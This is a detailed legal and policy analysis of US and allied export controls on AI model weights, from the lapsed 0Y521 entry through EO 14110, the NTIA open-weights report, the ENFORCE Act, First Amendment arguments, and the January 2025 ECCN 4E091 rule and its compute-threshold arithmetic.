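An entry in the series lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has asked an international group to adopt the same control. Any further extension needs a special finding by the head of BIS. The government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic kept the group from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS used both extensions.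 Its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* lists the software as reverting to EAR99 on 6 January 2023 and shows no further extension, so the control appears to have lapsed then, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out.

### Classifying a weight file in 2023

Suppose that in mid-2023 an American laboratory had trained a closed language model and asked its lawyers to classify the weights.

Model weights do not fit the export-control definition of software, which has to consist of instructions, because they are a table of numbers. One can argue that weights work as instructions, since they determine the model's behaviour far more than the code around them does, but the definition is based on the form of a program rather than its effect.

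The "technology" category fit weights better in one respect, since it includes information necessary to use an item and nobody can operate a model without its weights. But the weights are most of the model, so calling them information about it is awkward. A more practical obstacle was that most technology entries on the control list cover know-how for goods or software listed elsewhere on it, and the list did not include AI models in 2023.

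If weights were neither software nor technology, the only category left was commodity, which suits a hard drive better than the numbers stored on it. A lawyer could therefore have argued that weights met none of the three definitions and fell outside the EAR. Few companies would have risked penalties by relying on that argument, and BIS effectively rejected it in 2025 by listing weights as technology.

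Some existing entries could have covered an unusual model. Flynn pointed out that the list already included software specially designed to develop, produce or use controlled goods. Another entry, ECCN 4D004, covered software specially designed to create or deliver programs that break into computers. A model built only for that purpose might have qualified, but a general-purpose assistant that could write malicious code would be hard to describe as specially designed for it.

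Model weights therefore probably fell under EAR99, however lawyers labelled them. A laboratory could send them without a licence to most buyers in most countries, including a private company in China.

### The rules that still applied

As Cremean notes, controls on recipients and uses apply to American items whether or not the Commerce Control List names them. Because of these controls and the embargoes, some exports of EAR99 weights still needed a licence.

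| Rule in 2023 | Needed a licence | Did not need one under that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | Sending weights to a university in Iran | Sending them to a university in China |
| Entity List | Selling weights to Huawei | Selling them to an unlisted Chinese internet company |
| Weapons end uses | Supplying weights that the seller knew would help develop biological weapons | Supplying a buyer whose weapons work the seller had no reason to suspect |
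| Military-intelligence rule | Supplying a Chinese military-intelligence agency | Supplying an ordinary Chinese army unit |
| Limits on US persons | An American helping a foreign biological weapons programme install a model | An American helping a Chinese bank install one |

China was under an American arms embargo but not a general trade embargo, so ordinary unlisted goods could go there freely. BIS had a rule on military users in China, but it covered only a set list of items, which did not include EAR99 items. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the rule to everything subject to the EAR, but it had not finalized the change by the end of the year. The Entity List filled part of the gap, since it included many Chinese military institutes and suppliers.

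The limits on US persons were unusual because they covered activities as well as exports. An American could violate them by helping a weapons programme use a publicly downloadable model, even though the model was outside the EAR.

These rules worked best against an identifiable bad customer. Rafaelof similarly argued that the Entity List is useful against particular organisations, while a control on a technology deals better with a broad risk. A listed company could set up a new, unlisted firm to make the purchase, and the seller would be liable only if it knew, or had good reason to know, who was behind it. The first buyer needed a licence to forward the weights to Huawei, but BIS was unlikely to detect the transfer. The government would not usually have had a record of the first sale either, because exporters do not have to file customs records for software or technology that needs no licence.

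### One laboratory, three ways of supplying a model

The same laboratory could have supplied its model in any of the following ways.

If the laboratory posted the weights on a public website for anyone to download and pass on, the exclusion for published material took them outside the EAR. The laboratory needed no licence and did not have to notify anyone, since the notice requirement for some encryption code did not cover weights. Anyone, including Huawei, could download the file. If the laboratory instead gave the weights only to researchers it approved and forbade them to share the file, the weights did not count as published. They stayed subject to the EAR as EAR99, and the laboratory had to turn away applicants from Iran or on the Entity List unless it had a licence.

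A laboratory that sold model weights to a bank in Frankfurt was exporting an EAR99 item to Germany. It would have checked the bank's name against the government's lists and considered whether anything about the deal suggested a prohibited use. It could then have sent the file the same day without a licence. The bank could later have copied the weights to its Shanghai branch, which was a reexport but also needed no licence. A copy for an office in Tehran would have needed one. The laboratory's contract probably restricted the bank more than export law did, because the laboratory had a commercial reason to stop the file from spreading.

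If a company in Beijing used an API to query a model on a server in Virginia, the cloud opinions indicated that the laboratory was not exporting the software and did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. Even a company on the Entity List could arguably have used the service, since the list restricts the supply of items and the customer did not receive the model. The model's answers could in principle contain controlled technology, and knowingly helping a weapons programme was still forbidden. Just Security wrote that access to the two Anthropic models restricted in June 2026 had not been under any export control before then. OpenAI left China off its list of supported countries in 2023 by choice.

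### Why the controls went to chips

BIS took its most important step on AI on 7 October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chip-design software and chip-making equipment. According to Cremean, the aim was to slow or even freeze China's ability to develop AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, had already recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, particularly semiconductors, according to Abdelhady's *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

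Export controls suit chips better than weights. A chip is a physical object that a company has to make and ship, and only one buyer can have it at a time. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a smuggler has to move many of them, whereas a single leaked weight file can supply any number of users. Chip controls also affect models that nobody has trained yet, including those that Chinese companies design themselves, while a control on American weights affects only models that American companies have already made.

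The chip supply chain was also concentrated. Flynn reported in 2020 that firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment. Each year, one firm produced a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, at about $116 million each. BIS could seek cooperation from a few governments and watch a few sellers. It had no such option for software that programmers all over the world were copying and improving.

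Flynn wanted controls on chipmaking equipment first, and warned against new controls on chips until those were in place. He cited Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used Chinese designs, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. The Chinese chip industry gained the revenue and experience that Intel lost. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips and equipment together, which partly addressed his concern, because Chinese firms would find it harder to make replacement chips without the equipment.

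Critics still doubted that the policy would last. Cremean expects hardware controls to bring marginal short-term benefits and thinks they may be counterproductive overall. Cloud computing was an obvious weakness, and American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes reports that China-affiliated companies were using restricted chips and advanced American models over the internet. The 2022 chip controls therefore did not prevent access to API-served models, and they did not stop a laboratory from selling its weights to an unlisted Chinese buyer that already had enough chips to run them.

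### Lists in other countries

Other governments had much the same gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Russia, but not China. Members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items, and each controls them under its own law. The dual-use list had no entry for model weights. Its notes also exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination, so an open-weight model would probably have been exempt even if weights had been on the list.

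The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 takes much of its list from Wassenaar and has a similar exemption. Its definition of export is worded more broadly than the American one in that it includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. That could matter for remote access if the EU listed weights. In 2023 a French developer selling an unlisted model abroad mainly had to consider sanctions and the rules on weapons and certain military uses.

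Britain kept most of the EU list after Brexit, along with the public-domain exemption. In May 2022 it brought China under its controls on military end use, which can apply to unlisted items. A British developer could therefore have needed a licence to supply an unlisted model to the Chinese army. The main American rule on military users did not apply in such a case. Britain added its own controls on some quantum and semiconductor technologies in April 2024, but not on weights.

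*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts American powers into controls on listed items, end users, end uses and services, and describes gaps between the American and allied systems. Such gaps would have weakened an American control on weights, since a buyer could have turned to a developer in a country without one. The EU's November 2025 update to its control list added quantum computers and more chip-making equipment, but not model weights. At the end of 2025, the Wassenaar and British lists did not include weights either.

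China came closest to controlling trained AI systems. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and in August 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. President Trump was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. Much of the app's value lay in the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees, and the change meant ByteDance needed the Chinese government's approval to transfer that algorithm to a foreign buyer.

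Although the Chinese entry does not mention weights, it describes what the technology does, so it could plausibly cover a recommendation system's weights as well as the code and know-how around them. The entry gave Beijing leverage for years. In September 2025, after talks with the United States over TikTok, a Chinese official said the two sides' framework agreement included licensing the algorithm.

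## Proposals to control weights and the free-speech objection, 2023 to 2024

American officials began to discuss controls on model weights in 2023, after a capable language model spread online without its developer's permission. Over the next two years, the White House ordered companies to report on their weights, members of Congress proposed new authority to control exports, and the Commerce Department studied whether to restrict open models. Civil-liberties groups replied that publishing weights might be protected speech.

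### The LLaMA leak and later open releases

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers it had approved. Within days someone else had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator. The published exclusion does not address material posted without its owner's consent, so the legal status of the leaked copies was unclear, though the weights were probably EAR99 anyway.

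In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators accepted that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws, and that it could stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they wrote that a company can update a model it hosts, while criminals can keep using one they have downloaded. They asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead.

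Meta, by contrast, let the public download Llama 2 in July 2023. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models. The French company Mistral deliberately put one of its models on BitTorrent.

The debate's best-known example came from a November 2024 Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy, had used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. They had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta research executive called a drop in the ocean. Their paper said ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain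 how they had measured this or whether the army used the tool.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the ChatBIT project unauthorised. However, the terms let users pass the model on, so the weights most likely counted as published under the EAR, and the researchers could download them without an export licence. ChatBIT is good evidence that Chinese military researchers wanted American open models, but it does little to show that they gained much from them. That same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models for military purposes, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies.

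### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model with safeguards against such uses still qualified. Companies had to report:

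- their training plans and how they protected the training process;
- who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce chose other criteria, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10^26 threshold at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of that threshold.

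The order required a company above the threshold to tell the government who held its weights, but it did not restrict exports. The company could still publish its weights or sell them to an unlisted buyer in China. The order gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy on open weights.

### The NTIA report and marginal risk

The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the President on communications policy. It received 332 comments and published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July 2024. The report assessed "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what the world already has. A risk had to meet three conditions:

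1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater with these models than with other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the models people can already download.

Suppose an open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. If a user could get the same explanation from a closed model with a cleverly worded request, the risk fails the first condition. If a web search would turn it up, the risk fails the second. If last year's open models already give it, the risk fails the third, since restricting the new model would not remove the old ones.

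Applying this test, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA thought future models might be different, particularly if developers trained them on specialised data or improved their multi-step reasoning. It expected the largest near-term effect on cyberattacks to be in phishing and other deception, and noted that hackers already had free tools and that defenders could use the same models. The clearest harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented, but people made it with models of fewer than 10 billion weights, too small to meet the order's definition.

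The evidence on China was mixed. Many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so a Chinese laboratory could build on one and avoid much of the training cost that the chip controls were meant to raise. But wide use of American models could keep other countries building on American technology. OpenAI told NTIA that serving its model through an API had helped it disrupt state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT. NTIA pointed out that these hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

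NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. In particular, it recommended measuring how long open models took to match the leading closed ones.

The third condition creates a problem that NTIA partly acknowledged. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find proof that a model is dangerous only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Several releases could also each pass the test by adding only a small risk, while the total risk grew large. NTIA proposed treating closed models as an early warning, since open models tended to match them within months or years. That requires the government to know what closed models can do. The executive order's reports would have helped, but President Trump rescinded the order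 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Commerce's plans and the ENFORCE Act

While NTIA was studying open models, other Commerce officials were considering a control on closed ones. Reuters reported in May 2024 that the department might restrict exports of closed models to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and might use the 10^26 threshold from the executive order (Taipei Times, 2024). No model was thought to have reached that threshold, although the research institute Epoch AI considered Google's Gemini Ultra close, so the rule would mostly have applied to future models. The officials were far from a formal proposal.

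That same week, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), or ENFORCE Act. The bill would have amended ECRA in three places and an emergency-powers law in one.

Section 2 expressly included model weights in its definition of an "artificial intelligence system", which would have ended the argument over whether weights were software, technology or neither. A "covered" system was one that could seriously threaten national security and foreign policy, for instance by making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The definition also covered models that could reasonably be expected to have such abilities, or that someone could foreseeably modify to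 gain them. It resembled the executive order's definition but left out the minimum number of weights. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

Section 3 would have let the President control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with specific covered systems or technologies identified under section 1758. An American engineer helping a Beijing laboratory train a covered model could have needed permission even if the work involved no American item.

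Section 4 added the power to require licences for Americans' exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and for their help in developing, running or repairing a covered system. The power extended to "items that are not subject to control" under ECRA's other provisions. ECRA already used those words in its limits on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes. Applied to AI, they could have covered an American company that published its weights, because the exclusion for published material only takes an item outside the EAR.

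Section 5 of the bill would have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but generally protects the exchange of information and publications. That protection excludes certain export-controlled material, which the Act still defined by reference to a repealed statute. The bill would have referred to ECRA instead and dropped wording that tied some of those controls to non-proliferation or counter-terrorism. The drafters called this an update, but it would also have made it easier to argue that export-controlled weights were no longer protected.

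The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, so a leading company could sell its most powerful model to China without applying for a licence. It was largely true in 2024 that such a sale needed no licence. The claim about legal authority is more doubtful, because BIS could add technology to its control list under existing law and did so for weights in January 2025. The summary also claimed that BIS could do nothing about Americans working in Chinese laboratories on AI that could produce biological weapons. Existing limits on US persons already covered knowing support for such weapons, but not help with dangerous general-purpose models that had no known link to a weapons programme or military-intelligence agency.

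Supporters stressed that the bill imposed no control by itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* said it would settle BIS's authority over weights. The software industry group SIIA (2024) objected that the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, was better suited to assess them, and that encryption controls were a poor precedent. The committee approved an amended version 43 to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

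### Are weights speech?

The reports of possible export controls prompted a constitutional argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote in its comments to NTIA that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor any measures on open models (CDT, 2024). It also led a coalition letter warning that broad export controls on weights might be harmful and impractical. The letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, cited the line of cases that includes *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

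Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and that nobody reads weights that way. He printed a short program beside a block of weights. Anyone with basic training can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. He compared weights to object code, which the Ninth Circuit had declined to rule on.

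Rozenshtein also rejected the idea that anything informative is speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, yet this does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. The first was distributing weights as a protest, which would carry a message. The second was a restriction that stopped people from using a model at all. This could violate their rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code were not speech. He thought the second exception seldom mattered, because most people use models through the cloud and do not need the weights.

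He extended the argument with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended a California safety bill. They argued that no person writes the weights, and that developers design a general model to be able to produce nearly any statement, including ones the developers reject. They regarded such models as tools for expression, which the Constitution protects less strongly than expression itself.

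The fullest reply came from the lawyer Michel Paradis, who argued in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that weights are data and that the instructions are in the separate program that runs them. Paradis argued that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech that its developers selected and weighted. The Supreme Court had written earlier the same month, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. The article added that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and that Chinese officials vet models because of the ideas they convey. To the objection that weights are unreadable numbers, Paradis replied that a music file is also unreadable until a machine decodes it,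 and that music is protected even though it states no proposition. Paradis limited the claim to language models and set aside models of subjects such as protein folding.

Both arguments have weaknesses. A music file plays the recording its maker chose, whereas the same weights can produce an essay for or against almost anything. Paradis concedes this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive. Rozenshtein's account of weights as instructions fits poorly with how models work, since a separate program does the calculating. Rozenshtein also gives too little consideration to researchers who download weights to study them. NTIA credited Llama 2 with enabling research into how human feedback shapes a model's behaviour. For such researchers, weights resemble a scientific dataset. Rozenshtein's answer, that people mainly use weights to run models, is a good reason to reject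 a general right to distribute them but does not settle the researchers' case.

His argument also depends on people having another way to use a model. If the government restricted API access as well, the video-game exception would matter much more. Barthold (2026) later argued in *AI + 1A* for protecting AI outputs, partly because Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source.

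### Scrutiny and prior restraint

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate them if the rule passes the applicable constitutional test. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. It requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a rule that restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Paradis favours strict scrutiny for rules on language models, though he notes that the government has sometimes satisfied it in national-security cases. The three Lawfare contributors favour intermediate scrutiny. They note that courts have upheld restrictions on source code for evading copyright protection because of what the code does. In one such case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a DVD-decryption program as speech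 but upheld an order against distributing it.

The level of scrutiny may depend on how a control defines dangerous models. A computing threshold does not depend on what a model expresses, which favours intermediate scrutiny, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous small ones. A definition based on ability can be more precise. If the danger is that a model will break into computers, the control resembles the order in *Corley*. If the danger is that a model will teach a novice to grow a pathogen, the harm comes from what it tells someone, so a court could treat the control as a restriction on content. The ENFORCE Act's definition included both kinds of danger. The government would have a strong case that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would need evidence that the model adds to the danger. In July 2024, NTIA had found no such evidence for existing models.

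A rule that developers must get a licence before publishing weights would also raise the objection that it is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. If it does, they expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for model releases as an "administrative" prior restraint with procedural safeguards. By contrast, they say the government could justify classifying AI research as secret only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

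If weights are speech, a scheme for licensing their publication would probably need fixed standards, firm deadlines and a route to court, safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel found lacking in the encryption rules. Export licensing might fail this test because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

The free-speech objection is weaker for private supply, because a company selling secret weights to one foreign customer is hardly addressing the public. The closed-model control that Commerce was considering in May 2024 would therefore have avoided much of the dispute. No court had ruled by the end of 2024 on whether weights are protected expression, and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) was still examining the question in April 2026.

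### The policy arguments and what changed

The main argument for restricting open release was that developers who release weights openly can no longer control the model's safeguards or who uses it. A restriction might also have slowed Chinese developers who were building on American models.

Opponents answered that developers abroad would keep publishing weights, so the risks would remain while investment and talent left the United States. They also valued open weights because universities could examine the models, small companies could build products without paying for training, and hospitals could keep patient data on their own machines. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubted that open weights would help innovation and accountability as much as advocates claimed. NTIA also observed that weights have limited use without computing power, data and skilled staff.

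Two of the premises changed soon afterwards. One was NTIA's finding that no model gave extra help with biological weapons. By 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices meaningful help, so the finding was no longer a sound basis for policy. This strengthened the case for restricting the most capable open models, although the companies' tests did not prove that the danger was real.

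The other premise was that the United States led China in AI. In May 2024 the Reuters story, carried in the Daily Mirror as *U.S. eyes curbs on China's access to AI software*, put China about two years behind in developing its own AI software. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 American companies were increasingly using Chinese open models, which were cheaper and nearly as good as American ones. By then, stopping American developers from publishing weights would have denied Chinese laboratories much less than in 2024, and would have left them more of the market for open models.

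## The January 2025 control on closed model weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The entry and its notes fill about one of the 41 pages of the rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025). BIS classed weights as technology and relied on its existing ECRA powers, which supporters of the ENFORCE Act had thought too weak.

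The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the control as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 13 January 2025, before the public had commented. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security standards for storing weights. BIS had received 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised companies to prepare, because the firm expected the same policy concerns to motivate Trump's officials. But in May BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

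### BIS's reasons

BIS argued that the weights are the part of a model most worth controlling. The architecture is often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train. BIS already restricted the chips needed for training, and a foreign buyer who could import trained weights would need fewer chips.

BIS also cited how easily safeguards can be removed and weights copied. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model might permanently have access to the model's full abilities. The dangers BIS listed were military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A licence requirement would give officials time to study each generation of models before the weights spread.

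The evidence for the danger was mainly a forecast. BIS reported that technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. It published no supporting test results, so companies had to take the forecast largely on trust. Six months earlier, NTIA had found that existing models gave no extra help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The two statements are compatible, since BIS was writing about models that were only starting to appear.

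### The threshold and how to count operations

ECCN 4E091 covers "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are any values a model learns in training, so the term covers weights and also biases, the constants a model adds during its calculations. Unlike the definition in Executive Order 14110, the entry does not refer to what a model can do or how many weights it has. BIS kept the order's main computing threshold but dropped the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

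BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought controlling the weights of smaller models would achieve nothing. Companies had already stored those weights in many countries, and foreign developers offered similar models.

The count includes every mathematical operation in a model's initial training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task or style. Collecting and preparing the data does not count, and neither does answering users' queries. BIS illustrated the method with a single layer of a model that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights:

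1. In the forward pass, the layer turns inputs into outputs. This takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust the weights to reduce the error. This takes twice as many, or 4N operations.
3. Each item of training data therefore takes 6N operations, and D items take 6ND.

For a language model, an item is a token, which is a word or part of one, so the number of operations is roughly 6 × weights × training tokens.

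| Weights used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 100 billion, out of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |

The top row describes a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. It is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The bottom row describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. BIS does not discuss this design, but the entry counts operations, so it seems right to multiply by only the weights used for each token. Two models with a trillion weights each, trained on the same data, could therefore differ in whether they reach the threshold.

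The formula leaves out some steps, including part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. BIS requires developers to count all relevant operations, so a developer whose estimate was 9.5 × 10^25 operations would need a fuller calculation.

### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

A developer could not avoid the threshold by training in stages. A closed model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train would become subject to the control if its developer used another 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it.

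Developers could also stay below the threshold by having a large model write training data for a small one, a form of distillation. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability with far less computing. BIS therefore required developers to add some of the large model's operations to the small model's count if more than 10 per cent of the small model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model. The developer must add the operations spent generating the data. If the large model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must also add all the operations used to train it.

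Suppose a laboratory uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model with a trillion weights. It then uses 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train a second model, with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. The first model generated 3 trillion of those tokens, a fifth of the total, and the laboratory has not published them. Generating each token takes two operations per weight, because it needs only the forward pass, so generating the 3 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^24 operations.

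| Part of the count | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the data | 6 × 10^24 |
| Training the large model | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Total | 1.32 × 10^26 |

The small model is controlled, although its own training used only about a sixteenth of the threshold number of operations. If the large model's weights had been public, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. If the laboratory had published the generated text, or had used it for only 5 per cent of the training, only the small model's own 6.3 × 10^24 operations would have counted.

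BIS set limits to keep the total from growing too fast. Different versions of one model count as a single source. When several closed models supply more than a tenth of the training, the developer adds only the operations used to train the one that took the most. No operation counts twice, even if the same original model helped to train several of the sources.

The synthetic-data rule closes a loophole, but it is crude. A company that used a frontier model to write practice sentences for a small translation model might have to add all the computing used to train the frontier model to its count, regardless of what the small model had learned. A company that bought the sentences through an API would usually not know how much computing that was, and the entry gives no method for estimating it.

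### Why open weights stayed outside

The entry excludes weights that count as published under section 734.7 of the EAR. BIS described this exclusion as consistent with its general practice and also defended it on policy grounds. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.

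BIS concluded that, for now, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Opponents of restrictions had already raised most of the benefits BIS listed, such as safety research by outsiders and products from small companies. BIS added that governments could examine the models for dangers, and that small companies had used open models to make many of the leading translation applications. It said less about the risks and quantified neither the risks nor the benefits. It promised to keep watching for risks from open models and to consider what action they might require.

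Someone who downloads an open model and trains it further in private creates new, unpublished weights. Controlling all such weights would have defeated much of the purpose of the exclusion, so BIS left them outside the entry unless the extra training takes more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than a quarter of the moving threshold for closed models, whichever is higher. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the figure in the regulation would normally prevail. It also makes more sense, because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

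A model that went over the allowance would be controlled only if its total also reached 10^26 operations. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to the largest Llama 3.1 model would have a total of 6.8 × 10^25 and would need no licence under the entry. If it added 6.5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26 and the new weights would be controlled unless the threshold had risen.

### The moving threshold

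BIS did not want to control closed models that were weaker than one anybody could download, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, in three steps:

1. Find the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
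3. Exclude any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If the estimate were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations would need no licence under the entry. The estimate was not supposed to fall if someone later found a more efficient method, so exporters could rely on it. They could classify a model themselves, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify it. The entry does not require the open model to be American, so a Chinese release could have allowed American closed models to be exported without a licence under the entry.

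The mechanism does not quite do what BIS intended, because it compares training operations rather than ability. As a result, open developers' progress loosens the control less when they train more efficiently. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model as good as the best closed ones, along with a method for training it with 5 × 10^25 operations. The estimate could then be no higher than 5 × 10^25, too low to raise the threshold above 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would stay under control even though anyone could download an equally capable one.

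The opposite error is also possible. If the threshold had risen to 3 × 10^26, a closed developer with better, secret methods could have trained a model stronger than any public one while staying below the threshold.

### Licences and the favoured countries

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including Canada, or to transfer them between companies within a foreign country. BIS gave regional stability as the reason. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, North Korea and Syria.

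BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside a list of favoured places. The list included the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, Norway and the EU members Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other six were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it had chosen places where the government acted to stop technology being diverted and where companies were likely to put advanced AI to good use. The regulation limits the presumption of denial to recipients based outside the list, but BIS's explanation is inconsistent. In one passage BIS says it would presume denial for every application, and in another it promises a presumption of approval for the places on the list.

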